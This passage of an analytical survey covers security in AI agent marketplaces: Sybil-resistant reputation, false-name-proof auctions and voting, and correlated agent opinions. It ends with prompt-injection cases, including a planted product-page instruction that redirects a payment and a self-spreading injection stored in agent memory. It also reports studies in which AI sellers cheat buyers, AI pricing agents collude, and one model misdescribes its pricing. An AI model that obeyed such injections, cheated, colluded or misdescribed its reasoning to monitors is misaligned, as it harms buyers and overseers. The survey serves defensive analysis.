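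The feedback rule allows a second attack, in which a malicious buyer destroys trust between honest participants. Suppose a rival buys $10 of cables from an honest supplier and praises the supplier, which creates a $10 link from the rival to the supplier. The rival then pays a dealer $10 along a route that starts with this link, and complains about the dealer's goods. The contract destroys $10 of trust on every link of the route, including links between participants who did nothing wrong.

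AgentValve makes this attack expensive in two ways. An attacker can get links into the honest part of the network only by paying honest sellers and praising them, and each complaint uses up the links it travelled through. The contract also limits the length of routes. If a route can have at most *L* links, Zhang and colleagues prove that each dollar an attacker pays to honest sellers can destroy at most *L* − 1 dollars of trust between honest participants. Short routes give better protection but also block more honest payments, as the tests on the Ethereum network show:

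| Routes allowed for each payment | Payments approved | Most honest trust destroyed per dollar paid |
|---|---|---|
| One route of up to 2 links | 13% | $1 |
| Up to 4 routes of up to 6 links | 41% | $5 |
| Up to 8 routes of up to 10 links | 50% | $9 |

The attacker may also lose less than the dollar paid, because the rival may have wanted the cables anyway, or a seller could refund the payment without removing the link it created. A malicious buyer can also block other buyers without making a complaint, by leaving trust reserved until the deadline and then reserving it again.

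In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, the money at risk stayed at the fixed limit. Under two rules that added up all positive feedback, it grew in proportion to the number of identities. The results confirm that the software matches the proof but don't add much other evidence.

A more serious limitation is that the $30 in the earlier example limits only what buyers can have at risk at one moment, so their losses over time can be larger. Suppose the feedback deadline is one week and buyers take three weeks to discover that their goods are fake. The contract treats their silence as neutral and releases the trust each week, so the fraudster can take $30 three times. A longer deadline would reduce this loss but tie up honest participants' trust for longer. A dealer can also raise the limit through honest service and then steal the larger amount.

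Approving a common payment costs between $0.04 and $0.21 at the Ethereum prices Zhang and colleagues used. That is trivial for a server order, but many agents make payments of about a cent, which is less than the approval costs.

### Anduin: ratings from payments alone

AgentValve requires buyers and sellers to adopt a new contract. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ask whether a buyer could instead get a trustworthy rating from payments that agents have already made. They work at Circle, which issues the digital dollar used in most of these payments. Their data cover 66 million payments made over 157 days from March to August 2026 through x402, the payment protocol for agents. The payments totaled only $6.1 million, and the median was one cent.

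Anduin starts from the sellers that a buyer already pays. It finds other buyers who pay those sellers, then looks at where else they spend money. Suppose the purchasing agent has paid a price-data service $4. Buyer X has paid the same service $8 and a new parts-search service $8. Buyer Y has paid each service $1. Anduin treats these payments as limits on a flow that runs from the purchasing agent through the price-data service, then through X and Y, to the parts-search service.

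In the strictest version, the agent's own $4 limits the total, so the parts-search service scores 4. Sellers often tie because many of them reach the same limit. The *amplified* version multiplies the agent's $4 by the number of buyers who connect the two services, here two, so the score rises to 8.

A dishonest seller can create fake buyers that pay it any amount, because the money returns to their common owner. But these buyers count toward its score only if they also pay a seller that the purchasing agent already uses, and the attacker does not get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who spends *m* dollars at honest sellers can give its own service a score of at most *m*, however many fake buyers it creates. The attacker can reach exactly *m*, so manipulation is still possible for anyone willing to spend that much.

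The study tested accuracy on 813 buyers who went on to pay an established seller they had never used before. It checked how often each method had ranked that seller first among an average of 381 candidates. It also calculated what an attacker would have to spend to rank first for all 813 buyers.

| Ranking method | Ranked the buyer's next seller first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
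|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of buyers with a seller in common | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Strict flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Amplified flow is almost as accurate as counting similar buyers, and it makes first place about 23 times as expensive for an attacker to take. That cost is about 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in the previous 90 days. Counting all buyers appears to protect first place best, but it predicts poorly and an attacker can reach the top 25 for $310.

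Individual buyers are much less well protected. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, but an attacker could take first place in that buyer's ranking for $291. A fraudster hoping for one $20,000 order would pay that. The cost of the attack rises with what the buyer and others have spent at the sellers they share, so a buyer who normally makes small purchases has weak protection when placing a large order.

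The accuracy figures also measure what buyers chose next rather than whether they were happy with it, so a popular but poor service would score well. The 813 buyers were only 0.6% of those in the 90-day sample, because most did not buy again in the following month. The results may not hold for the rest. A buyer with no history gets no ratings, and other buyers get no rating for a new seller until someone who has paid one of the same sellers as them also pays the new one.

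### What each design takes for granted

Anduin's proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the sellers a buyer already uses. If that assumption fails, a fraudster who runs both a cheap, useful price-data service and a dishonest parts shop can have fake buyers pay the service and recover the money. Those fake buyers then link the service's honest customers to the shop for little more than transaction fees. The proof also assumes that no honest buyer who shares a seller with the buyer relying on the score has paid the dishonest seller. It therefore covers manufactured praise but not a seller who earns a good reputation and then exploits it.

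AgentValve can tolerate a dishonest seller that honest buyers already trust, because its limit includes that trust. But it needs honest roots, and it works best when buyers can recognise bad service before the deadline. It also does not rank acceptable sellers. A buyer could use Anduin to make a shortlist and AgentValve to limit what it risks on the seller it picks, although nobody has tested the combination.

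### Experiments with AI buyers and sellers

These designs use fixed rules to protect buyers. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) tested how well AI buyers protect themselves. In a simulated used-car market, 12 sellers faced 12 buyers over 50 time steps. One deceiver ran 0, 3, 6 or 9 of the sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones. Buyers saw up to five listings at a time, along with each seller's reputation, which was the share of its last ten votes that were positive. When a dishonest seller's reputation fell below 0.3, the deceiver replaced it with a new name that started at 0.8.

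With three dishonest sellers, the deceiver earned less than 5% of the market's revenue. When nine of the twelve sellers were dishonest, it earned 10–17%, depending on which of three AI models did the buying, so the buyers were clearly avoiding many bad offers. But trade fell from about ten bids per step to six, so honest sellers lost business too.

Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputations while dishonest ones fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but buyers did not use this gap consistently. Telling buyers to compare price, description and reputation cut the deceiver's share by about 30% in the market with six dishonest sellers. Each setting was run only three times, so small differences between models mean little. Because a new name started at 0.8, a deceiver could also regain a higher score by changing names.

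In a second simulation, the sellers themselves could choose whether to cheat. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, ran a market five times with ten sellers, ten buyers and ten rounds, using the older GPT-4o model for all of them. A seller made $4 on a high-quality product and $6 if it passed off a low-quality one as high-quality. In every round, the researchers interviewed each seller about five known weaknesses of reputation systems:

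| Situation in the question | Dishonest or opportunistic option | Share of answers that chose it |
|---|---|---|
| This is the last round | Switch to low quality | 100% |
| The seller has many bad reviews | Return with a clean record | 63.4% |
| Buyers have no information yet | Sell low quality | 43.4% |
| The seller wants a better reputation | Cut prices to gain one quickly, perhaps to exploit it later | 23.2% |
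| Ratings appear late | Cheat before they appear | 16.2% |

Lei and colleagues conclude that the agents exploit these weaknesses without instruction and that every seller planned to cheat at the end, but the interviews are weak evidence for this. Each question offered two options, one of which described the exploit, and the last-round question was explicitly hypothetical. The sellers' standing instructions also told them to maximise profit and listed the gain from misrepresenting quality. The answers show what a model will endorse, which may differ from what it would think of or do.

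The sellers' actions are better evidence. They took new identities about 11 times per run, roughly once per seller, although their instructions also listed this option. They also sold low-quality goods as high-quality, but it is unclear how often. The paper gives 131.6 such units listed per run in one place and 45.8 in another, although it also reports that every listed unit sold.

Buyers in this market had enough money to buy everything, so a bad rating never made a seller lose a sale. A seller that cared only about profit would therefore have cheated every time. The fact that most sales were honest is some evidence about how GPT-4o behaves, but very little about whether ratings work. Better evidence of cheating before an exit comes from eBay, where a 2010 study cited by Lei and colleagues found that human sellers' negative feedback rose by 44% before they left.

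The researchers also let sellers back a claim with an $8 deposit, which the buyer could win by proving the claim false. Cheating then pays less than honesty if buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims. Deceptive sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, and both sides earned more. But when the researchers told sellers that competitors were cutting prices, the deposit made little difference, reducing deceptive sales only from 9.8 to 8.0.

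Only real buyers could leave ratings in either experiment. The results therefore show how AI agents respond to dishonest sellers and discarded names, but not whether thousands of false reviews would fool AI buyers.

### When a model summarises the feedback

A buyer's agent may also read another AI model's summary of the reviews. If models lean towards praise, a dealer could look better than its reviews justify, even without false buyers. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) warns that a summary favouring positive reviews can leave out problems customers reported and lead others to buy the wrong product.

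The evidence for a general bias towards praise is mixed. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that 14 of 16 models leaned towards good outcomes when they judged probabilities, but forecasting is a different task from summarising reviews. In a direct test on Amazon reviews, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that the most common change between review and summary was from positive to neutral. This happened in about 6–7% of cases for most of the models and 21% for one small model. These models are old, and newer ones may behave differently, so a marketplace should test its own summariser for bias both towards and against praise.

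Better prompts may not be enough. *REFER* (2025) tested prompts that direct a model's attention to how often each opinion occurs, but their effect on review summaries varied by model.

A more promising remedy is to let the model read the feedback but not set the score. In a study of repeated negotiations, *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) has each agent count the positive and negative things that a counterpart did and cite the rounds where they happened. Polite wording does not count as positive. Ordinary code then computes the trust score. In the standard version of this method, *P* positive and *N* negative events give a score of

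(*P* + 1) / (*P* + *N* + 2)

A dealer that delivered eight orders and missed two would score 0.75, whether or not it apologised. The model can still miscount, but a person can check the events it cites. The study did not test the method on marketplace reviews, where accurate counting would not help if the reviews were false. Its agents avoid false reviews by using only their own records, so an agent has no information about a dealer it has never dealt with.

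## Which auction and voting rules still work when one party can use many names?

A marketplace that cannot reliably tell which agents share an owner can still choose rules under which extra names bring no advantage. Economists call such rules false-name-proof. A rule can be safe against lying without being false-name-proof. Suppose the marketplace offers one reconditioned server at a fixed $5,000 and picks the buyer at random from everyone who says it is worth at least that much to them. Nobody gains by lying about what the server is worth to them. But if ten buyers enter, one of them can add nine more names and raise its chance of winning from 1 in 10 to 10 in 19. The example follows one in Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004), *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions*.

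A second-price auction of the same server would have been safe. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so another bid from the same owner can only raise the price. Extra names become a problem when the marketplace sells several items at once and some buyers want them only as a set.

### One buyer, two names

Suppose the marketplace auctions a server and a matching storage unit. A rival bids $10,000 for the two together and nothing for either alone. Another buyer, the attacker, values the pair at $12,000.

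The standard rule for such auctions is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. It accepts the combination of bids with the highest total, and each winner pays for the loss it causes the other bidders:

payment = (best total the others could get without this bidder) − (total the others get with it)

If every party uses one name, nobody can do better than bid honestly, because a bidder's bid affects what it wins but not the price of what it wins. The attacker can instead enter as two firms, one bidding 9 for the server and the other 9 for the storage unit.

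| Winning bid | Others' best total without it | Others' total with it | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One name, 12 for the pair | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| First of two names, 9 for the server | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Second of two names, 9 for the storage unit | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The two names bid a total of 18, which beats the rival's 10, and the attacker pays 2 instead of 10. The price falls because, when the rule sets the price for one name, it counts the other name's win as a benefit to a different bidder.

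The same two bids would win even if the attacker valued the pair at only 5. A single honest bid of 5 would lose, and the rival would get the pair for 5. By using two names, the attacker gets the pair for 2, even though it is worth 10 to the rival. The pair therefore goes to the party that values it less, and the seller gets 3 less. If each name bid 10, the attacker would pay nothing.

The attack carries some risk. If a third buyer bids 8 for the server alone, the attacker's first name pays 8 and its second name pays 1, so an attacker who values the pair at 5 loses 4. The attack is safest when few other buyers want the items separately.

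A seller can also earn more by splitting into several names. Suppose the manufacturer's agent wants servers delivered and installed. One firm would do the whole job for 10, and a second firm could deliver for 1 and install for 1. Under VCG, the second firm receives 10, the cost of the next best offer. If it poses as separate delivery and installation firms, each name receives 10 − 1 = 9, or 18 in total. Buying a route through a network has the same structure, and *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (2011) cites a proof by Du and colleagues that no rule for this problem is both efficient and false-name-proof when one seller can own several links.

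### Why no auction rule fixes this completely

Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction for sets of items can be false-name-proof and always give the items to the bidders who value them most. With the rival still bidding 10 for the pair, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose two separate buyers each want one item and value it at 9. They should win. Either of them should still win if its value were just over 1, since it would then add enough to the other's 9 to beat the rival. The rule cannot charge such a buyer more than about 1. It also cannot charge a buyer more for reporting 9, or the buyer would report the lower figure. Each therefore pays about 1 at most.
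2. Suppose instead that one buyer values each item at 9 and the pair at 18. It should win both. It could pose as two separate buyers and pay about 2, so a false-name-proof rule cannot charge it more than that.
3. Now suppose the buyer values the pair at only 5. The rival should win. But this buyer can report that the pair is worth 18 and get it for about 2, so lying pays.

The proof depends on buyers like the rival, who want a set and have little use for part of it. VCG is false-name-proof when every bid treats the items as substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one item never makes the bidder drop another. An auction of identical servers qualifies if each extra server is worth no more to a buyer than the one before. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves that a bidder also gains nothing from extra names when the other bidders' combined demand has diminishing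 returns. An auctioneer cannot confirm this by checking bidders one at a time, because their combined demand may not have diminishing returns even when each bidder's own demand does.

When buyers do want sets, a false-name-proof rule must give up some value. The simplest option is to sell everything as one bundle, which makes the sale a single-item auction again. If two buyers each value one item at 9 and the rival values the bundle at 10, the rival wins, and the sale creates 8 less value than it could have. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) presents a false-name-proof rule called LDS that did better than a single bundle in simulations. LDS still cannot guarantee that the items go to the buyers who value them most.

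### Small shares and deposited budgets

In some markets, participants swap bundles of goods without using money. BRACE, a mechanism for such exchanges, calculates artificial prices from what everyone reports wanting. In a large market, one identity hardly moves these prices, so it gains almost nothing by lying. Nag (2025), in *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges*, found that this protection extends to owners with many identities if the largest owner's share of all identities shrinks towards zero as the market grows. If an owner instead keeps, for example, a tenth of the identities however large the market becomes, and benefits from moving the prices, its gain from coordinated lying does not disappear.

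Where names are free, anyone can hold a tenth of the market by registering enough of them, so the result is mainly an argument for making names costly. Nag gives a threshold. In a market with *n* identities, creating *k* of them should cost at least

*k* × *K* / *n*^(1/2 − ε) + *k* × *C* / *n*

The first term covers what the owner gains by lying under each name, and the second covers what it gains by moving prices. *K* and *C* are constants that depend on the market, and ε is a small positive number. The required cost per name falls as the market grows, roughly halving when the number of identities quadruples. Nag does not estimate the constants for a real market. The result also assumes that prices are unique and respond smoothly to demand, which BRACE does not guarantee.

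Auctions for bidders with limited budgets have a condition that a host can enforce more easily. Suppose a host sells computing time by *adaptive clinching*, in which the price rises steadily. When the other bidders can no longer afford all the remaining time, a bidder "clinches" the hours they can't afford, buying them at the current price. If 100 hours remain at $0.75 an hour and the others can afford only 80, the bidder gets 20 hours at that price. The price then keeps rising for the rest.

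Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sybil-Proofness of Generalized Adaptive Clinching and Implications for Blockchain Mechanism Design* that a bidder cannot gain by splitting into any number of names in this auction, provided the names' declared budgets add up to no more than the bidder's real budget. The names can report any values. A host can enforce the budget limit without knowing who anyone is by collecting each declared budget as a deposit before the auction, since the same dollar cannot back two names. On a blockchain, the host must collect deposits in one block and settle in a later one, because otherwise a bidder could borrow the deposit and repay it within a single transaction.

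This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof for sets of items, because hours of computing time are interchangeable and no bidder needs a complete set. Zhang and colleagues also extend their result to blockchain exchanges where people trade in both directions, but they use a weaker form of efficiency and assume that nobody can block other people's bids. If traders can overstate their budgets, no deterministic rule for such an exchange can combine honest bidding with that weaker efficiency, even when every trader has only one name.

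### Votes

Deposits are less useful in a vote where every member is supposed to count equally. When the marketplace's members vote on whether to remove a dealer, the voting rule should not let anyone gain by casting the same vote again under another name, or people would add names. It should also never leave members worse off for voting, or they would stay away. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) shows that under a rule with both properties, an extra identical vote does not change the outcome.

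The result can therefore depend on which opinions the members express, but not on how many members hold each one. A vote of 100 to 1 for removal has to produce the same result as a vote of 1 to 100. A rule that treats both options alike can do this only by leaving the result to chance.

*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer) identifies which voting rules still work when one voter can use many names, if the rules may use chance. These rules sometimes pick an option at random. The rest of the time, they draw two options at random and choose the one every voter prefers, or toss a coin if the voters disagree. If the two options were to remove a participant or keep it, a single dissenter could turn a 100-to-1 vote for removal into a coin toss.

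A host can do better by treating "yes" and "no" differently. Bonifacio and Fioravanti cite a result for several yes-or-no decisions in which a member's view on one does not depend on the others. If a rule is false-name-proof, resists lying and treats the decisions alike, it approves a proposal either when at least one member votes for it or only when all do. The marketplace could use the first kind of rule to let any member pause a suspicious payment until a person has checked it. A thousand objections under false names would then have no more effect than one. But any member could delay every payment, so the pause would have to be short or carry a penalty for the objector if the payment turned out to be sound.

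Charging for votes also helps, but mainly in large electorates. Suppose control of the marketplace's dispute panel is worth $50,000 to a dealer and each vote costs $5. To keep the dealer from profiting by buying extra votes, each one must raise its chance of winning by no more than 5/50,000, or 0.01 percentage points. When both sides have some votes, a side with a lead of 50 could then win at most 50.5% of the time, and it would need a lead of 5,000 to be certain of winning.

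### Eleven opinions or one?

Agents may also pool their opinions on a question of fact, such as whether a dealer's servers are genuine. Copies can make the majority less accurate even if nobody is trying to cheat. If eleven agents are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 99% of the time. That falls to 80% if all eleven are copies that make the same mistakes, or even if only six are, because six form a majority by themselves.

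One response is to make similar reports share their influence. In *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026) propose a *clone-robust* rule of this kind for news feeds. A simple version links messages that are within a certain distance of each other on a chosen measure of similarity. It puts linked messages with exactly the same neighbours into one group, gives every group equal weight and divides that weight among its members. It then averages the results over a range of distances, so no single cut-off determines what counts as a copy.

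Suppose a feed has ten unrelated messages with 10% of the weight each, and an attacker adds 90 exact copies of one. If every message counted equally, that message and its copies would together have 91% of the weight. Under the clone-robust rule, they still have 10% in total.

The guarantee weakens quickly when the copies differ. If the rule weights all distances equally and the copies differ by a thousandth of the largest distance, the upper limit on the attacker's share rises from 10% to 30%. This increase grows with the square of the number of original messages, so in a large feed the limit is useful only for nearly exact copies. The attacker's actual gain may be smaller than the limit, but an attacker can avoid the rule entirely by writing sufficiently different messages.

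Similarity can also mislead in the other direction, since honest agents with separate evidence may write almost the same report. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) shows that a reader cannot tell from reports alone whether the evidence behind them is separate. Bara calls a report an *epistemic Sybil* if it adds no information to the reports already received, regardless of its author or wording.

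Suppose a buyer thinks a dealer's servers are equally likely to be genuine or fake. Two agents, each right 70% of the time, then report that they are genuine. If the second agent copied the first, the chance that they are genuine is 70%. If the agents inspected the servers separately, it is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84.5%

The reports are identical in both cases, so a buyer who sees nothing else must give the same answer in both. Any answer will be wrong by at least 7 percentage points in one of them.

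Bara tested the consequences with a small language model that read short memos and estimated a fictional company's revenue. A program combined the estimates into a range that was supposed to contain the true figure 95% of the time. With one estimate, the range contained it 94% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, that fell to 26%, because the program treated the estimates as independent and made the range far too narrow. With 16 estimates from 16 different memos, the same method produced a range that contained the true figure about 93% of the time.

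The estimates shared the memo's own errors, and the model also tended to misread a memo in the same way each time. Bara's figures imply a correlation of about 0.81 between the errors of two estimates from one memo. In Bara's model, *m* such estimates are worth

*m* / (1 + 0.81 × (*m* − 1))

independent ones, so 32 of them are worth about 1.2.

Grouping the reports by their wording did not solve the problem. In sets of four reports, writing the explanations in different styles raised the average number of groups by 1.4, even though the evidence was the same. Using four sources instead of one raised it by only 0.04. Bara chose the styles to make the test hard and used one model on one task, so the result shows that this kind of check can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice.

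A buyer needs to know each report's *provenance*, including the model that produced it and the documents, data and other agents' reports it drew on. The buyer also needs an estimate of how strongly shared sources and models make errors coincide. When Bara's program had both, its ranges contained the true figure 94–95% of the time, even when 32 estimates came from one memo.

Provenance records can still miss a common source, for example if two documents both rely on a third that neither cites. Agents also have a reason to hide shared sources if reports with separate sources count for more. Signed records of the services each agent used, like those in the AUDIT proposal, could make shared sources harder to hide. Bara suggests cryptographic proofs that two reports have no recorded source in common, which would keep the sources private, but leaves the details to future work.

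### Checking identities or changing the rule

A host can verify owners strictly and use the most efficient rules, or skip the checks and accept the lower efficiency of a false-name-proof rule. Selling the server and storage unit as one bundle could waste $8,000 of value, which would justify spending a few hundred dollars to check the bidders. For an auction of $20 parts, bundling without checks is probably the better choice.

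An auctioneer using VCG needs to check only the winners, because a losing name can never lower the price its owner pays. If two winners have the same owner, the auctioneer can combine their bids and charge the owner as one bidder. The attacker who bid 9 and 9 would then pay 10, the same as under one name. This works only if the auctioneer can identify the real owner behind each company, and it does not stop separate owners from colluding.

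A host that sells computing time by adaptive clinching can rely on deposits instead of identity checks. The dispute panel has more reason to verify every voter, since the alternatives are to toss a coin, give every member a veto or charge a fee that honest voters also pay.

Verifying owners is not enough when a system pools agents' opinions, because eleven agents with eleven verified owners may all use the same model and read the same web page. If three agents have separate evidence, make independent mistakes and are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 90% of the time. A buyer would do better to pay for those three than for eleven that all make the same mistakes.

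## What can still go wrong once every agent is authenticated?

If the marketplace has verified the owner, software and budget of every agent it admits, it knows who sent each message and what the sender may do. It still doesn't know whose instructions the sender was following, because a language model takes its instructions from text, and some of that text comes from strangers.

In *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page, an email or another agent's reply. The model receives this text in the same stream as its operator's instructions, and applications cannot reliably separate the two, as *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) explains. Developers train models to prioritize the operator's instructions, and some label outside text as data. Sophisticated attacks still get through, according to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026).

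### One planted instruction and four valid checks

The manufacturer's purchasing agent asks a sourcing agent from another company to compare server dealers. One dealer has hidden a sentence in its product page that tells any AI reading it to recommend this dealer and to give a different account number for payment. The sourcing agent's model obeys, and the order goes through:

| Step | What the check confirms | What nobody checks |
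|---|---|---|
| The sourcing agent reads the page | The page came unaltered from the dealer's domain | Whether the page contains instructions to a model |
| The sourcing agent sends its recommendation | A known operator's agent signed the message just now | Whether the operator's instructions or the page shaped the recommendation |
| The purchasing agent places the order | The manufacturer authorised it to buy servers for up to $20,000 | Whether the manufacturer would have chosen this dealer |
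| A payment agent pays | The purchasing agent signed the order, and the amount and account match it | Where the account number came from |

Every signature is genuine, which helps the attacker because the purchasing agent has good reason to trust a known operator more than a stranger's web page.

Security engineers call the purchasing agent a *confused deputy*, a program that someone else tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. Otsuka and colleagues point out that OAuth does not prevent this, since it confirms only that a token is valid and covers the action. They also note that a call to an MCP tool carries no verifiable link to the consent that justified it. An investigator may therefore be unable to tell afterwards which text led to the payment.

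An injected instruction can also tell an agent to pass it on to other agents. Researchers have shown such text spreading through email assistants, group chats and direct messages between agents. In *AgentWorm* (2026), the text also gets into a file that the agent loads at the start of every session, so restarting the agent does not remove it. Posts on Moltbook could be rewritten, which gave injected instructions another way to spread.

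How far an instruction spreads depends on how many agents each affected agent writes to and what share of them obey. If each writes to 20 others and 4% obey, each affected agent leads 0.8 others to obey on average, and the spread dies out. But an attacker can have the request repeated in different words. If five attempts each have an independent 4% chance of success, about 18% of recipients eventually obey, and the average rises to 3.7. Limiting every agent to five new contacts would reduce it to 0.9, so a host can stop the spread even if no agent is immune to the instruction.

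Authentication does not slow the spread, because every message comes from a genuine agent. It does help with the clean-up, since signed messages show who wrote to whom. Revoking an affected agent's credential stops it from trading. Its operator must also remove the text from its memory and files before the agent gets a new credential, or it will spread the text again.

### Intent or identity?

Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that sites will be able to use the web's new identity layer for agents to find out who is visiting, but not whether to let them in. The server order supports this, because all four checks identified the right party. Otsuka and colleagues also list verifying intent among five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes.

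A host can't observe an agent's intent directly. If it asks the agent to declare its purpose, a diverted agent may declare whatever its new instructions call for. The host can compare an action with the permission the principal recorded, but it needs to know who the principal is to find that permission.

Identity also matters after something has gone wrong. The marketplace has to stop the affected agent without stopping thousands of others, then find the agents that run the same software. The manufacturer needs to know which company ran the sourcing agent before it can claim its money back. WorkOS had no such information when an unidentified agent copied its records in October. Flanagan asks why anyone should want to identify agents, and containment and blame are good reasons, though neither would have prevented the payment.

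### Sellers that keep prices high without agreeing to

Agents can also do harm while following both their principals' instructions and the marketplace's rules. Suppose two dealers sell the same server, which costs each of them $4,000. Ten buyers a week choose the cheaper dealer, or split evenly if the prices are equal. If both dealers charge $5,000, each makes a profit of $5,000 a week. A dealer that cuts its price to $4,990 gets all ten sales and makes $9,900. If the other dealer responds and both sell at cost from then on, the dealer that cut its price first gains $4,900 in one week and loses $5,000 in every later week.

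A dealer that values next week's income at a fraction *d* of this week's should therefore keep its price high when

5,000 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 9,900

which means that *d* must be at least 0.495. If ten dealers share the sales, each makes only $1,000 a week and *d* must be at least 0.899. Agents that can change prices every minute meet either condition easily, because the next period is only a minute away.

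Economists call this *tacit collusion*. The dealers have different owners, exchange no messages and make no agreement, so identity checks find nothing wrong. The condition shows only that high prices can last, and experiments are needed to show whether agents reach them.

As *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts, Fish and colleagues ran early experiments in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) to test whether language-model pricing agents would reach prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) reproduced the original set-up, in which two sellers offered similar but not identical products. Average prices came close to those that would maximise the sellers' joint profit.

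They then tested identical products, where the cheaper seller takes every customer. The result depended on how the sellers used the model. Prices stayed high when each agent set a price every period after reading the full record of recent prices, including its rival's. When each agent instead read a summary of past results every 25 periods and set the probability of charging each price on a list, prices soon fell almost to the lowest on the list.

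To find out why, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature of the original set-up at a time, running each version five times. Asking for probabilities instead of a price made little difference. Prices fell most when the researchers hid the rival's prices or replaced the full record with a summary. Single runs varied widely, so the results are better evidence of which features matter than of how much each one matters. The agents' written notes fit this pattern. Between 96% and 99% of the notes discussed the rival when the agent could see the rival's prices and the full record, compared with between 3% and 6% when it could see neither.

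The outcome also depends on the agent's rival. In one run, a language-model agent faced a simple program that raised its price after every sale and lowered it after every failure to sell. The agent matched the program's price each time, and both reached the maximum price by period 21. Another rival, a better-informed learning algorithm, stayed just below the agent's high prices and took 71% of the profit over 300 periods. The agent gave up its high price after about 200 periods.

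Real markets are likely to contain a mix of agents, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that this makes high prices harder to sustain. In its model, an agent that cares less about future income gains more from undercutting, which is the role of *d* in the example. Evidence from real markets mostly concerns older software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software but not when only one did.

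The marketplace cannot reliably hide dealers' prices from each other, because buyers need to see them and a dealer can enrol a second agent as a buyer. It also cannot rely on reading the agents' reasoning to detect collusion. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine models in markets with two and three sellers. The most collusive model reported its cooperative intent accurately but misdescribed how it set its prices. The model that described its pricing most accurately still charged more than the competitive level in both kinds of market. A monitor that looks for dishonest reasoning would miss this second model, so the marketplace has to watch prices.

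### Crowding and small groups

Agents can also overload a service they share. Suppose the marketplace's stock checker can answer 10,000 requests a second, and each of 1,000 members may send 20. Members usually send about five, so the service runs at about half its capacity. When a dealer announces a sale, all the purchasing agents check at once and 20,000 requests arrive. Half of them fail, although no member has exceeded its limit. If the agents retry the failed requests a second later while still sending new ones, 30,000 arrive, and the backlog keeps growing.

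Anbiaee and colleagues include missing rate limits and quotas among twelve weaknesses in agent protocols. In this example the limits exist but add up to twice the capacity. Limits of ten requests each would be safe but would slow members down unnecessarily on quiet days. Tightening the limits as the service fills up, or charging a small fee for requests at busy times, would waste less capacity. Either measure has to apply to each principal, not to each agent.

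Groups of agents also settle on conventions, such as which registry to consult or which delivery terms to assume, and a minority can change them. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) describes agents that repeatedly met in pairs and tried to pick the same name. Once a population had settled on one name, the researchers introduced agents that always used another. The whole population switched when these agents reached a critical size, but a smaller minority produced only a mixture of names.

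The critical size was larger when the minority had to displace a name that the model was inclined to choose. Populations running Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct abandoned the weaker name even without a committed minority. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reports that the pattern of connections between agents also matters. Its experiments compared committed agents placed among the best-connected members, among the least-connected or at random, with 200 runs for each size of minority. The critical size was the smallest minority that changed the convention in at least half of the runs.

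A marketplace therefore can't set one percentage below which a bloc of agents is harmless. The bloc doesn't have to be dishonest to cause harm. A software supplier whose product runs a fifth of the purchasing agents could change a default setting in one update and lead the other agents to change their behavior too.

### A compromised issuer or registry

Every host that accepts an issuer's credentials depends on that issuer's security. An attacker who steals the issuer's key can create credentials for any agent, real or invented, whereas a stolen agent key only lets the attacker pose as that agent. Short-lived credentials do not help, because the attacker can keep issuing new ones. The issuer cannot revoke credentials it doesn't know about, and if hosts stop trusting its key, they also shut out all its legitimate agents. Agent systems could copy a partial remedy used for website certificates.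 Certificate issuers record every certificate in public logs, browsers can reject any that are missing, and website owners can search the logs for certificates that someone else obtained in their name.

Using several issuers can make this risk smaller or larger. Suppose each of five issuers has an independent 1% chance of compromise in a year. A marketplace that accepts a credential from any one of them has a 4.9% chance of facing forged agents, almost five times the risk with a single issuer. If it requires credentials from two, the chance falls to about 0.1%. An agent with credentials from three could also keep trading if the marketplace stopped trusting one of those issuers. The 0.1% figure is much too optimistic if the issuers use the same cloud provider or the same signing method.

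If hosts look up a dealer's public key in a registry, an attacker who can alter the registry can replace that key with its own. Hosts will then accept the attacker's signatures as the dealer's and reject the real ones, so the attacker may not need an issuer's key.

Anbiaee and colleagues describe an easier attack on MCP, where programs find servers by name and description. No central registry enforces the names, so an attacker can register one that resembles the name of a familiar service. The researchers consider set-up the most important stage for security because later checks rely on the names and keys recorded then. They also warn that old permissions can survive an update that should have removed them.

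A host can remember a dealer's key from an earlier deal and hold payment if the key changes unexpectedly. This doesn't protect a first-time customer, who needs a second source for the key or a public record of changes to the registry.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

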